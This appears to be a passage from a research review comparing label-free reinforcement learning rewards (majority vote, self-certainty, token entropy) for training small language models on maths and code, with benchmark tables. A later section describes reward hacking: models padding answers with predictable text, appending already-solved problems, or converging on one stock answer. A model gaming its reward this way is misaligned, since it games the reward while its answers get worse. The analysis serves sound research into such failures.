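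On AMC, single responses from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were over 20 points more accurate than the untrained model's majority answers from 16 samples. Under the sharpening theorem, accuracy should have levelled off near that of those initial majority answers. Votes on other questions could explain the difference, as Wilson and colleagues argue. Better formatting could also explain it, since a model that often fails to finish its responses leaves few answers to count.

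The main TTRL experiments compare the vote with the untrained model and with ground-truth training, but not with a certainty reward. Agarwal and colleagues likewise compared EM-RL mainly with supervised training. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, EM-RL matched or beat GRPO and a related method, RLOO, both trained on 60,000 labelled examples. The paper's only comparison with consensus involved no training, so it doesn't show which reward trains a better model. In that comparison, a method that lowers entropy while the model generates text was three times as efficient as self-consistency on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems.

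Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the two families directly in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*. Their method, RENT, uses the length-averaged token entropy reward in GRPO, with five rollouts per question. They too trained on the test questions, except for GSM8K, which has a separate training set. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in percent. The format reward is 1 if the answer is in the required form, and the random reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

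| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 90.6 | 76.2 | 42.3 | 11.0 | 31.1 | 50.2 |
| Format only | 91.3 | 77.4 | 45.8 | 15.6 | 33.8 | 52.8 |
| Random | 91.0 | 77.4 | 45.9 | 15.6 | 34.2 | 52.8 |
| Self-certainty | 92.9 | 78.3 | 52.5 | 20.0 | 33.7 | 55.5 |
| Majority vote | 93.3 | 82.2 | 52.1 | 17.2 | 34.6 | 55.9 |
| Token entropy (RENT) | 91.1 | 82.3 | 51.8 | 27.0 | 36.5 | 57.7 |

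Token entropy has the best average only because of AIME, where it leads the vote by 9.8 points, or about three questions. Without AIME, the averages are 65.6 for the vote, 65.4 for token entropy and 64.4 for self-certainty. The vote was also at a disadvantage because RENT's five rollouts give a much noisier majority than the 64 that Zuo and colleagues used.

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Qwen2.5-3B reached similar peak accuracy whether the reward was token entropy or self-certainty, but accuracy later declined in the entropy run.

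### Mathematics against code

That paper also contains the best-known comparison between Intuitor and a voting reward. Each run trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model, for 58 steps on the 7,500 training questions of MATH. The hyperparameters were the same for every reward, with seven rollouts per question. LiveCodeBench tests whether a model can write working programs, MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test across many subjects, and AlpacaEval measures the percentage of instructions on which a judge model prefers the response to a reference one.

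| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O | MMLU-Pro | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 | 37.7 | 3.7 |
| Ground truth | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 | 40.3 | 6.9 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 | 39.8 | 6.2 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 | 37.9 | 7.1 |

On mathematics, models trained with the vote as the reward scored as well as those trained with the answer key, and models trained with self-certainty scored two to three points lower. The gap on MATH-500 was 12 questions out of 500, or 2.4 points, and the sampling error of a single score on that test is about two points.

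The paper also tested Intuitor with four strengths of KL penalty, with 14 rollouts, and at a checkpoint after only 10 steps. Intuitor's scores ranged from 79.2 to 81.4 percent on GSM8K, always below the vote's 82.0, and from 59.8 to 64.4 percent on MATH-500, where the vote scored 63.6. The vote's lead is therefore more consistent on GSM8K than on MATH-500, although the paper varied these settings only for Intuitor.

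Intuitor's lead on code is less consistent than it appears in the table. Without a KL penalty, Intuitor scored 8.1 percent on LiveCodeBench, slightly below the vote. It scored 9.0 percent with a penalty of 0.0001, 15.3 percent with 0.005 and 13.0 percent with 0.01. On CRUXEval-O, Intuitor stayed ahead at every setting, scoring from 36.4 to 41.6 percent.

The paper attributes the code results to longer reasoning. The Intuitor model's responses to the MATH questions grew much longer during training, while those of the model trained on the vote hardly grew. On code tasks, the Intuitor model often wrote a plan before the program, while the model trained on ground-truth rewards usually went straight to the code.

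In the same paper, the ranking on mathematics reversed for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Self-certainty narrowly beat the voting reward on all six benchmarks, including GSM8K (72.3 to 71.0 percent), MATH-500 (47.6 to 47.2), LiveCodeBench (13.4 to 10.9) and CRUXEval-O (29.3 to 28.1). Self-certainty's wide lead on CRUXEval-O therefore appeared with only one model, a Qwen base model.

### Twelve benchmarks and three models

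Lu and colleagues ran a broader test, with TTRL and Intuitor as baselines for their own new method, so neither had the advantage of being the method they were proposing. They trained three models for one pass through the MATH training questions, with eight rollouts per question, and tested them on eight sets of mathematics questions and four of science questions. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

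| Model | Untrained | Majority vote | Self-certainty | Ground truth | Benchmarks on which the vote leads self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7 | 27.1 | 24.9 | 27.6 | 10 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0 | 35.6 | 34.5 | 36.1 | 11 of 12 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2 | 43.7 | 43.5 | 43.8 | 6 of 12 |

Training with the vote as the reward scored within about half a point of training with ground-truth rewards on every model. Self-certainty came close on the two Qwen models but barely improved Llama. This fits Wilson and colleagues' gradient measurements on the same Llama model, where the vote's average update pointed in nearly the same direction as the ground-truth update and Intuitor's did not.

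Self-certainty and the vote nearly tied overall on Qwen3-1.7B, but their scores differed widely on individual test sets. Self-certainty led on six, including AIME (15.2 to 12.1 percent) and a set of olympiad problems (44.3 to 40.8). On five others it scored below the untrained model. On GSM8K, for example, it lowered the score from 88.1 to 82.9 percent, while the vote left it unchanged. Lu and colleagues cut responses off at 3,072 tokens, and this model writes long chains of reasoning, so part of self-certainty's lead on hard questions could come from reaching an answer before the limit.

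All three studies report results on GSM8K and MATH-500, which allows a side-by-side comparison. The last two columns list the score for voting first, then the score for self-certainty.

| Study | Model | Training questions | Rollouts | How the checkpoint was chosen | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* | Qwen2.5-3B | MATH | 7 | Not stated | 82.0 / 79.2 | 63.6 / 61.2 |
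| *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH | 7 | Not stated | 71.0 / 72.3 | 47.2 / 47.6 |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GSM8K training set; MATH-500 itself | 5 | Not stated | 93.3 / 92.9 | 82.2 / 78.3 |
| Lu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH | 8 | Best accuracy on labelled MATH test questions | 78.9 / 72.3 | 47.6 / 41.5 |
| Lu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 8 | Same | 77.6 / 76.1 | 66.5 / 65.3 |
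| Lu and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | 8 | Same | 88.1 / 82.9 | 76.9 / 75.9 |

The consensus reward scores higher than the certainty reward on both tests in five of the six comparisons, and its average lead across all six is about 2.5 points. This is fairly consistent evidence that it has a small advantage on mathematics in models of this size.

### Learning to finish an answer

Agarwal and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that training brings out reasoning abilities a pretrained model already has. Training can also bring out more basic abilities, such as responding coherently to a chat-style prompt. In the Intuitor experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B initially answered only 0.2 percent of GSM8K questions correctly because it responded to these prompts with repetitive text. Intuitor raised this to 71.1 percent, and ground-truth rewards raised it to 74.7 percent. Both runs lasted 58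 steps, too few to teach the model arithmetic.

Other base models show the same problem, with scores that make no sense as measures of ability. In the Intuitor paper, the untrained Qwen3-14B scored 79.4 percent on MATH-500 but only 48.0 percent on GSM8K, whose questions are far easier. After Intuitor training, it scored 83.4 percent on MATH-500 and 86.4 percent on GSM8K. In Lu and colleagues' paper, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 50.0 percent on MATH-500 and 33.0 percent on GSM8K. After training on votes, it too scored higher on GSM8K, with 77.6 percent compared with 66.5 percent on MATH-500.

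Zuo and colleagues' results by difficulty point the same way. They split MATH-500 into its five official levels and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each level separately:

| Level | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens per response before | Tokens per response after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9 | 71.2 | 2,339 | 624 |
| 2 | 33.0 | 76.2 | 2,125 | 614 |
| 3 | 36.3 | 76.3 | 2,121 | 672 |
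| 4 | 32.5 | 58.7 | 1,775 | 784 |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3 | 39.2 | 1,751 | 985 |

The untrained model did worse on the easiest questions than on medium ones, and it used the most tokens on the easiest, with a limit of 3,072. It was probably solving many of them but then failing to stop or to give its answer in a form the grader could read. Zuo and colleagues infer from the smaller gains at higher levels that the model lacks the knowledge for harder questions. Both explanations fit the table, since a model that learns to stop will gain most on questions it can already solve.

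Starting scores also differ widely between papers. The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 32.7 percent on MATH-500 in the TTRL experiments and 50.0 percent in Lu and colleagues' experiments, presumably because prompting, sampling and grading differed. This 17-point gap is several times the gap between the vote and self-certainty, so gains over the untrained model are not comparable across papers, and a large gain may mainly reflect a low starting score.

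Prabhudesai and colleagues compared RENT with a format-only reward to test whether it teaches more than formatting. They conclude that it does, because RENT scored higher on MATH-500 for all six models they tried. However, the models were trained on the same MATH-500 questions they were tested on. On GSM8K, the only benchmark with separate training questions, RENT beat the format reward on three models and lost to it on three. The only large difference was for Mistral-7B-Instruct, at 49.2 to 39.3 percent. Most of the other models scored near the top of the scale and had little room to improve, so the GSM8K results are weak evidence against RENT, but also weak evidence that its gains carry over to new questions.

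Format also matters for the code results. In one LiveCodeBench example from the Intuitor paper, the model returned the empty code template before training and after 10 and 20 steps. By step 30 it wrote a plan and an incorrect program, and by step 40 it wrote a correct one. In another example, the model trained on ground-truth rewards returned the empty template, while the Intuitor model attempted a solution. Some of self-certainty's lead on code may therefore come from attempting more tasks rather than from reasoning better about programs.

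### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues suggested that even random rewards can improve Qwen models' performance in mathematics. If so, a gain from training with a majority vote or a certainty score as the reward does not show that the reward carried useful information.

Tests of this idea had different results. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that random rewards raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 2.6 points, about half the gain from voting or self-certainty. In the Intuitor paper, random rewards severely damaged Qwen2.5-3B, and the paper presents this as proof that its own gains are not trivial. The two experiments used different models and training settings, so they do not directly contradict each other, but they do show that random rewards do not always improve Qwen models.

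Prabhudesai and colleagues suggest that random rewards might work because gradients from correct responses add up while those from incorrect ones cancel. That could explain learning from partly wrong labels, but not from random rewards, which make a correct response less likely as often as they make it more likely. Before clipping, the average update from a random reward is zero, so a systematic gain must have another cause.

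One possible explanation is how the reported scores were chosen. The random and format-only rows in the paper's table are within 0.4 points of each other on every benchmark. An instruction-tuned model already follows the format most of the time, so the format reward, like the random one, gave it little to learn. Both rows may show the scores this set-up produces with almost no useful signal, for instance if each reported score is the best of several noisy checkpoints. Measured from 52.8 instead of 50.2, the average gains are 2.7 points for self-certainty, 3.1 for the vote and 4.9 for token entropy.

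Zuo and colleagues responded to Shao and colleagues by adding models from other families. On MATH-500, TTRL gained 15.1 points on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 10.2 on Mistral-Nemo, 5.4 on Ministral-8B and 10.1 on DeepSeek-Math-7B, so the gains from voting are not confined to Qwen. On AIME 2024, however, the two Mistral models and DeepSeek-Math-7B stayed below 4 percent, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 27 points, the most striking result in the TTRL paper.

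### Familiar questions

Qwen's large gains could also come from test questions in its pretraining data. MATH and GSM8K date from 2021, so any recent model may have been trained on them with their answers. Training toward confident or consistent answers could then make the model reproduce those answers more reliably, and the gain would not carry over to new questions.

The Intuitor paper addresses the concern about contamination by testing OLMo-2-7B, whose training data is public. Intuitor raised the model's MATH-500 score from 30.2 to 37.2 percent, while ground-truth rewards raised it to 37.4. Anyone can search the training data for leaked test questions, but the gain rules out contamination only if such a search finds none. The earlier transfer to code did not recur, as CRUXEval-O fell from 23.8 to 21.5 percent under Intuitor and to 21.8 under ground-truth rewards.

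Lu and colleagues' AIME questions are a cleaner test because they date from 2025 and 2026, after the release of Qwen2.5-Math and Llama-3.2, so the models cannot have memorised them. With eight responses to each of the 60 questions, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 23 of 480 right. Training with the vote raised this to 36, and training with self-certainty or ground-truth rewards raised it to 33. On Llama, the count fell from 15 to 10 with the vote and to 13 with self-certainty. The gains were thus small for Qwen and absent for Llama. This doesn't prove that the other test sets were contaminated, because AIME questions are also much harder, and 60 questions give only a rough estimate.

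Training on the test questions themselves inflates the gains in a more obvious way. Three papers used a vote to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and tested it on MATH-500, starting from scores between 41 and 44 percent:

| Study | Training questions | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | MATH-500 itself, 10 passes | +17.7 |
| Lu and colleagues | MATH training set, 1 pass | +6.4 |
| *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* | MATH training set, 1 pass | +3.6 |

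The number of votes also differed, so the choice of questions may not explain the whole difference. Zuo and colleagues respond to the concern about overfitting by showing that a model trained on one benchmark also improves on the others. This shows some transfer, but the headline figures still measure adaptation to a known set of questions. The smaller gains are the relevant ones for someone who wants a model that does better on new questions.

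### Single runs and labelled checkpoints

None of the three comparisons between a vote and self-certainty reports repeated training runs with different random seeds. Lu and colleagues used a single seed. Prabhudesai and colleagues give standard deviations, but these come from sampling the finished model several times, so they don't measure variation between training runs.

Two experiments on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct suggest that this variation, together with differences in set-up, can be larger than the effect of the reward. Both used Intuitor to train the model on MATH at a similar scale. The Intuitor paper found gains of 4.0 points on MATH-500 and 3.5 on GSM8K, while Lu and colleagues found a gain of 0.3 and a loss of 0.5. Self-certainty was level with a vote in the first experiment and about six points behind in the second. The experiments used different training temperatures (0.9 and 1.0)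 and different evaluation methods (greedy and sampled), but neither difference clearly explains the gap.

*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) found, in an experiment averaged over 16 seeds, that the order of training matters. Minimising entropy on a model that had already been through reinforcement learning steadily lowered its accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, whereas reinforcement learning after entropy minimisation raised it. The method uses entropy directly as a loss, so the result may not hold for entropy as a reward. If it does, certainty training would be most useful early, on models that have had little other training. Voting may be less limited in this way, since TTRL raised a Llama model that already reasoned well, having been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, from 51.7 to 69.2 percent on AIME 2024, though again it was tested on the questions it had trained on.

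Checkpoint selection most affects what these comparisons show about training without labels. Lu and colleagues tested their baselines every ten steps on about 5,000 labelled MATH questions and kept the best checkpoint of each. This favours rewards whose accuracy rises and then falls. The Intuitor run on Qwen3-1.7B reached 73.4 percent on these questions at step 30 but fell to zero by step 80, so its 43.5 percent average in the comparison depends on using labels to choose a checkpoint before the collapse. The questions also include all or nearly all of MATH-500, so the selection slightly inflates scores on that benchmark.

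Even a healthy run can peak early. In the Intuitor paper, Qwen2.5-3B scored 81.1 percent on GSM8K after 10 steps, but the main table reports 79.2. At step 10 it therefore trailed the voting method on that test by less than half as much. A developer could label a few hundred questions to decide when to stop, which would be much cheaper than labelling a whole training set, though the method would then need some labels.

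Labels can also influence training through the choice of hyperparameters. The Intuitor team found that its original recipe failed on Qwen2.5-7B from the start, because the model solved the given problem and then went on to an unrelated one. The team simplified the prompt, cut the learning rate to a third and sampled more responses per question. Reading a few outputs would have revealed the original failure. But when only the learning rate was left at its original value, accuracy rose briefly and then declined, which is hard to see without an answer key. Zuo and colleagues also had failed runs on AIME 2024 with a poorly chosen temperature or batch size. The model's entropy stayed high throughout those runs, a warning sign that can be detected without labels.

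## How each reward is gamed in long training runs

Short runs often end before most of the damage appears. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on majority votes over questions from *DAPO*, it at first matched or beat a model trained on the answer key in accuracy on three competition tests. With more training, the vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell and fewer of the rewards were correct. They varied the sampling temperature, mini-batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts for five label-free rewards, and accuracy eventually fell under nearly every setting. A run that combined the most stable settings lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the questions, before collapsing.

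Reward hacking occurs when training raises the reward without the model solving the problem. Certainty and consensus rewards can be hacked in different ways, so their failures look different.

### Certainty from predictable text

A certainty reward that averages over tokens rises when tokens become easier to predict on average. Solving a problem takes some hard-to-predict tokens, at points where the solution could continue in several ways. Training can therefore raise the reward by adding easy text or by dropping the hard tokens. For example, if a 300-token solution averages 0.4 nats of uncertainty per token and the model then repeats itself for 600 tokens at 0.02 nats each, the average falls to 0.15 nats although the solution is no better.

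He and colleagues compared the five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base over one pass through the questions, tuning the settings separately for each. The token entropy reward and the length-normalised log-probability led to repetitive text, while raw sequence probability made the responses too brief. Self-certainty and the majority vote declined most slowly, and neither collapsed within the pass.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* reports a similar split. With the summed log-probability as the reward, Qwen2.5-3B's responses shrank and its accuracy dropped sharply. Dividing that sum by response length produced overlong responses and unstable training in a run on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The token entropy reward did even more damage to Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already wrote a lot of repetitive text. After a few updates, the model produced the same character whatever the prompt. In a two-pass run on Qwen2.5-3B,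 the decline came later, and the responses also grew longer.

Self-certainty can also reward a model for leaving out the solution. Joarder and colleagues used this reward to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on the MATH questions for 340 steps. Average token entropy fell from 2.4 to 0.08 nats by step 60, and average response length shrank from about 990 tokens to about 100. GSM8K accuracy peaked at 72.9 percent at step 40, then fell to 64.8 at step 80, 44.9 at step 140, 22.4 at step 160 and zero from step 200 onward.

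By step 240 the model answered different word problems with almost the same text. In one sample it wrote that it would take a systematic approach, named the first step (finding Carl's weight), wrote that it would proceed, and then named the same step again without calculating anything. Most responses must have ended on their own, since the average length was only 282 characters and the limit was 3,072 tokens, although Joarder and colleagues describe this loop as running until the length limit cuts it off.

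Self-certainty is an average over tokens, so a response doesn't score higher just because it is short. The short responses have been explained partly by their smaller number of uncertain tokens, but that explanation fits a summed reward, not an average. The template scores well because nearly every token in it is predictable. It also leaves out the calculation and the answer, where errors are most likely.

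Models that collapsed on mathematics did not always collapse on other prompts. After 340 steps, Qwen2.5-3B scored zero on GSM8K but still 28.0 percent on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, down from a peak of 39.3. Joarder and colleagues attribute this kind of resilience to the fixed set of ten options. However, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had the same options and fell to 3.2 percent, well below random guessing. MMLU-Pro also uses a different prompt, with five worked examples, which may have steered the larger model away from its template.

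### An already solved problem

The Intuitor paper compares two training runs. In one, a frozen copy of the starting model scored the responses, and in the other, the current model scored its own (online scoring). Each update used 224 responses. Around update 100, the model trained against the frozen scorer began to append a second problem, already solved, to its answer. Response length jumped and validation accuracy collapsed. The run with online scoring stayed stable, and the paper concludes that online scoring prevents this kind of exploit.

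There is little reason to expect online scoring to prevent this gaming in general. Adding a routine problem and its solution raises the average certainty under either scorer, because such text is easy to predict for both the current model and the frozen one. Joarder and colleagues computed self-certainty online and still saw total collapse. In the Intuitor team's failed first attempt with Qwen2.5-7B, the model also became more likely to go on to an unrelated problem as training progressed. The frozen-scorer experiment is good evidence that a fixed scorer is easy to exploit, but not that an online one is safe.

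Padding can also look like careful work. In an example from Lu and colleagues, the task is to add up the proper divisors of 284 and then the proper divisors of the result. An Intuitor model solved it in 2,691 tokens at its best checkpoint. At the last checkpoint, it used 3,641 tokens, repeatedly listed and checked the divisors, and left out 142 despite having calculated that 284 ÷ 2 = 142. The wrong response had an average self-certainty of 101.6, compared with 93.7 for the correct one.

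Accuracy may fall before the text becomes visibly repetitive. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang et al. attribute the early gains to the model learning the output format and the later losses to it suppressing words such as "however" and "suppose". These words tend to appear where the reasoning could take a new direction, so the model is uncertain there and a certainty reward penalises them. He et al. object that base models start with more entropy than fine-tuned ones, yet perform worse and collapse sooner. Both observations can be true, because He et al. compare different models, whereas Zhang et al. describe how one model changes as it trains.

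### Agreement on one answer

A consensus reward depends only on the final answers, so templates and padding don't increase it. A model can game it by giving an answer that the other rollouts will also give. The simplest way to guarantee agreement is to give the same answer to every question.

A small invented example shows how this could start. Suppose the model skips the work in a share $q$ of its responses and just writes 1. On a hard question, the responses that do work through the problem reach their most common answer 30 percent of the time. In a large group, the stock answer wins the vote when

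$$q > 0.3\,(1-q)$$

which happens once $q$ passes 0.23. On an easy question, where worked solutions agree 90 percent of the time, $q$ has to pass 0.47. The habit therefore pays first on hard questions. Since all questions share the same weights, those early wins can raise $q$ on easier questions too, until the stock answer wins there as well.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) also used majority votes as the reward. According to Joarder and colleagues' summary, the model eventually collapsed completely and produced identical outputs regardless of the input.

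Joarder and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with cluster share as the only reward. The model's accuracy on GSM8K reached 75.0 percent at step 60, higher than at any point in the self-certainty run, and was still 71.8 percent at step 120, but it was zero at step 140. Accuracy on MATH-500, the harder test, declined earlier, falling from a peak of 55.6 percent to 35.4 percent by step 120 and 1.4 percent by step 140. This order matches the invented example, although one run cannot establish a pattern.

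After the cluster-share run collapsed, entropy and response length both rose, whereas both had decreased under self-certainty. Joarder and colleagues conclude that the model was writing long responses whose final answers fell into one dominant cluster. The evidence for this is the accuracy, entropy and length curves, since their printed examples of collapsed responses to mathematics questions come from the self-certainty run.

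Those curves fit how the reward works. Once every rollout agrees, cluster share produces no gradient, and it does not favour short or coherent reasoning. Recovery is also difficult. If six of seven rollouts give the stock answer and the seventh is correct, GRPO gives the correct one an advantage of −2.45 and each of the others +0.41.

The reward accuracy that He and colleagues track can reveal this exploit. Wrong answers outside the majority correctly earn zero reward, so reward accuracy can approach zero only if nearly all rollouts agree on wrong answers. In their majority-vote runs on the *DAPO* questions, reward accuracy was near zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40.

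Fine-tuned models resisted collapse for longer. A fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B improved at first and collapsed later than the base model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which learned to reason from another model's solutions, kept its reward accuracy above 80 percent throughout its run. Its answers probably agreed more often because of sound reasoning, which left fewer votes for a stock answer.

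### Why the verdicts on self-certainty differ

The Intuitor paper reports no reward hacking with online self-certainty. He and colleagues rank it among the slowest rewards to fail, and Joarder and colleagues report total collapse. The runs differ in several ways that matter:

| Study | Model | Questions per update | Peak learning rate | Length of run | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* | Qwen2.5-3B | 128 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 passes, about 117 steps | Stayed near its peak |
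| Joarder and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 126 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 340 steps | GSM8K: 72.9 at step 40, 0 from step 200 |
| Joarder and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 126 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 340 steps | GSM8K: 82.5 at step 40, 73.3 at step 160, 0 at step 340 |
| Joarder and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 126 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 240 steps | GSM8K: 88.5 at step 20, 0 from step 100 |
| Joarder and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 126 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 200 steps | GSM8K: 76.0 at step 40, 61.5 at step 200 |
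| Lu and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 64 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 pass, 115 steps | MATH: 73.4 at step 30, 0 at step 80 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 64 (default) | 1 × 10⁻⁶ (default) | 1 pass, about 266 steps | Slow decline without collapse |

He and colleagues trained on the *DAPO* questions and the others on MATH.

Training length explains much of the disagreement about Qwen2.5-3B. The main Intuitor experiments lasted 58 steps, one pass through MATH, and the longer comparison with the entropy reward lasted two passes, or 117 steps. In Joarder and colleagues' run, accuracy on GSM8K did not drop below half its peak until step 280, long after the Intuitor runs would have ended.

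The learning-rate schedule widens the gap. Both teams used a cosine schedule, which raises the rate over the first tenth of the run and then lowers it to zero by the end. A 58-step run is therefore equivalent to about 29 steps at the full rate, and a 340-step run to about 170. At step 58, the rate has reached zero in the shorter run but is still at 98 percent of its maximum in the longer one. Comparing these totals is safer than comparing passes through the data, because Joarder and colleagues used each batch of rollouts for two rounds of optimisation in the Qwen3 run and may have done so in their other runs. If they did, 340 steps cover about three passes rather than six.

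The learning rate is a likely cause of the failure on Qwen2.5-7B. In the Intuitor team's tests, this model stayed stable at 1 × 10⁻⁶ but declined at 3 × 10⁻⁶, the rate Joarder and colleagues used. From step 120, their model produced no correct response to any GSM8K or MATH-500 question, even with 8 or 16 samples per question. Joarder and colleagues conclude that a single reward fails more severely in more capable models, but the 3-billion-parameter model outlasted the 1.5-billion one at the same rate, so the evidence for a trend with size is weak. The higher rate seems to be harmful only in combination with a reward that training can exploit, since training with ground-truth rewards kept at least 96 percent of its peak accuracy.

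Intuitor is difficult to replicate exactly because the paper gives two versions of its settings. The main text gives a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and a KL penalty of 0.005, while the hyperparameter table lists 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 0.0005.

He et al. and Joarder et al. agree more than their summaries suggest. Both found a gradual decline on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the only model they share. He et al. also describe self-certainty as slow to fail relative to the entropy and probability rewards, but this is little evidence about whether it would keep working in a longer run. A KL penalty does not explain the remaining difference, because He et al. used none by default and still saw a milder decline than most of the other runs. Their lower learning rate and larger set of questions could both have helped, but the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

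The collapse that Lu and colleagues found within a single pass is harder to explain by the length of training. They trained in batches of 64 questions, so one pass took about twice as many updates as in the Intuitor experiments. They also started from Qwen3-1.7B, which is already fine-tuned, instead of the base model. Fine-tuned models lasted longer under a majority vote in He and colleagues' runs, but that protection may not extend to a certainty reward, which keeps producing updates after the rollouts agree.

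Decline is common, but its severity varies a great deal. Nearly all these results come from single runs, so the exact step at which a model collapses means little. Lu and colleagues did, however, test four variants of Intuitor on Qwen3-1.7B. Three discarded 10, 20 or 40 percent of the responses at random, and one gave a reward of 1 to the two most self-certain responses in each group of eight. All four peaked at between 72.7 and 75.9 percent and ended between 0 and 15.1 percent. In a separate comparison in the same paper, an Intuitor run fell only from 69.7 to 62.7 percent.

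Which family of rewards holds up better can depend on when the run stops. In Joarder and colleagues' experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model trained with self-certainty lost accuracy gradually from step 40 onward, while the one trained with cluster share held up until step 120 and then failed within 20 steps. At step 140, the self-certainty model scored 44.9 percent on GSM8K and the cluster-share model scored zero.

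### Small sets of questions

He and colleagues found that a vote is much safer when the set of training questions is small. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of the *DAPO* questions for 600 updates of 32 questions each. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 questions, but with 512 or more the model consistently hacked the reward. When they repeated the runs on 32, 128 and 512 questions with three random seeds, every run on 512 questions collapsed and none on 32 did.

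Repeating questions cannot be the cause, because the model saw each question 600 times in the smallest set, about 37 times in the set of 512, and barely more than once in the largest set of 16,384. The result fits Ding's theory that, with a larger set, a shared shift toward one answer has more time to grow before each question settles on its own.

He et al. suggest another explanation, that a model can overfit a few questions through local changes that leave its general behaviour intact, whereas a large set forces a broader change. As evidence, they report that the KL divergence from the starting model after 600 steps was 0.057 with 32 questions and about twice that with 512.

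This measurement is hard to interpret. Their formula compares whole responses, but raising an answer's share from 50 percent to nearly 100 requires a divergence of at least 0.69 nats, so the reported 0.057 is probably an average per token. They also measured it on the training questions. If the overfitting is local, the divergence should be large on those questions and small elsewhere, so the test would need to compare the two.

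Test-time training, in which a model trains on the unlabelled questions it has to answer, often uses small datasets. He et al. trained the same model on the 40 questions of AMC 2023. The vote reward and the true accuracy both rose and then levelled off, and accuracy on AIME 2024 also improved. Training on all 17,000 DAPO questions with the same batch size of 40 led to the usual rise and fall. They suggest this is why many papers on label-free rewards focus on test-time training.

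The experiments on set size used only majority votes, and the evidence for certainty rewards is more mixed. He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH-500 questions, one at a time, for 100 steps each, with length-normalised log-probability as the reward. On 22 questions, the correctness of the model's greedy answer did not change, and the model only became more confident in it. On the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

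Lu and colleagues used Intuitor for test-time training on five benchmarks, with Qwen3-1.7B and 40 steps each:

| Benchmark | Untrained | Intermediate checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.0 | 78.2 | 75.3 |
| Minerva | 33.2 | 35.5 | 32.2 |
| Olympiad | 32.9 | 33.4 | 30.4 |
| College | 54.8 | 57.1 | 55.0 |
| JEEBench | 19.2 | 22.7 | 20.7 |

Accuracy fell between the two checkpoints on every benchmark, and on two it ended below the untrained model's. Test-time training alone therefore does not make self-certainty a safe reward. These runs do not show that self-certainty fails on a set of only 32 questions, because MATH-500 is too large to count as small by He and colleagues' standard.

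### Training on wrong majorities

If voting makes the model repeat its own mistakes, it should do the most harm on a training set where most majority answers are wrong. To build such a set, He and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each *DAPO* question from the starting model and selected 32 questions where the most common answer was wrong and made up more than 40 percent of the responses. They then trained the model using votes among eight new rollouts. One or two of the votes were right at a few early steps, but none were after step 100, and the model gave the wrong answers more and more consistently.

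Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved. The gain cannot have come from learning correct answers to the training questions. The model may have learned to finish its responses with a readable answer, since a response without one cannot match the winning answer. Or training may have strengthened general habits that help on other questions, even though they led to wrong answers on the training questions. A control run with only a format reward would help separate these explanations.

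He and colleagues saw something similar with the log-probability reward. They trained six models, each on a single question for which the highest-reward response was usually wrong, and tested each model on two other questions. The models went from wrong to right on both. However, those were the two questions whose greedy answers had changed from wrong to right in the earlier experiment, when the model trained on them directly. The model may already have been close to the right answer on both, so the result shows that transfer is possible but not that it is common.

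In these experiments, the reward was a poor guide to what the model had learned. The vote reward approached 1 both on the random set of 32 questions, where accuracy stayed high, and on the set chosen because the majority answers were wrong, where the model learned almost nothing but errors. Performance on other tests held up in both cases. With a large set, the reward rose similarly, but the model lost the abilities those tests measure.

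### Warning signs without labels

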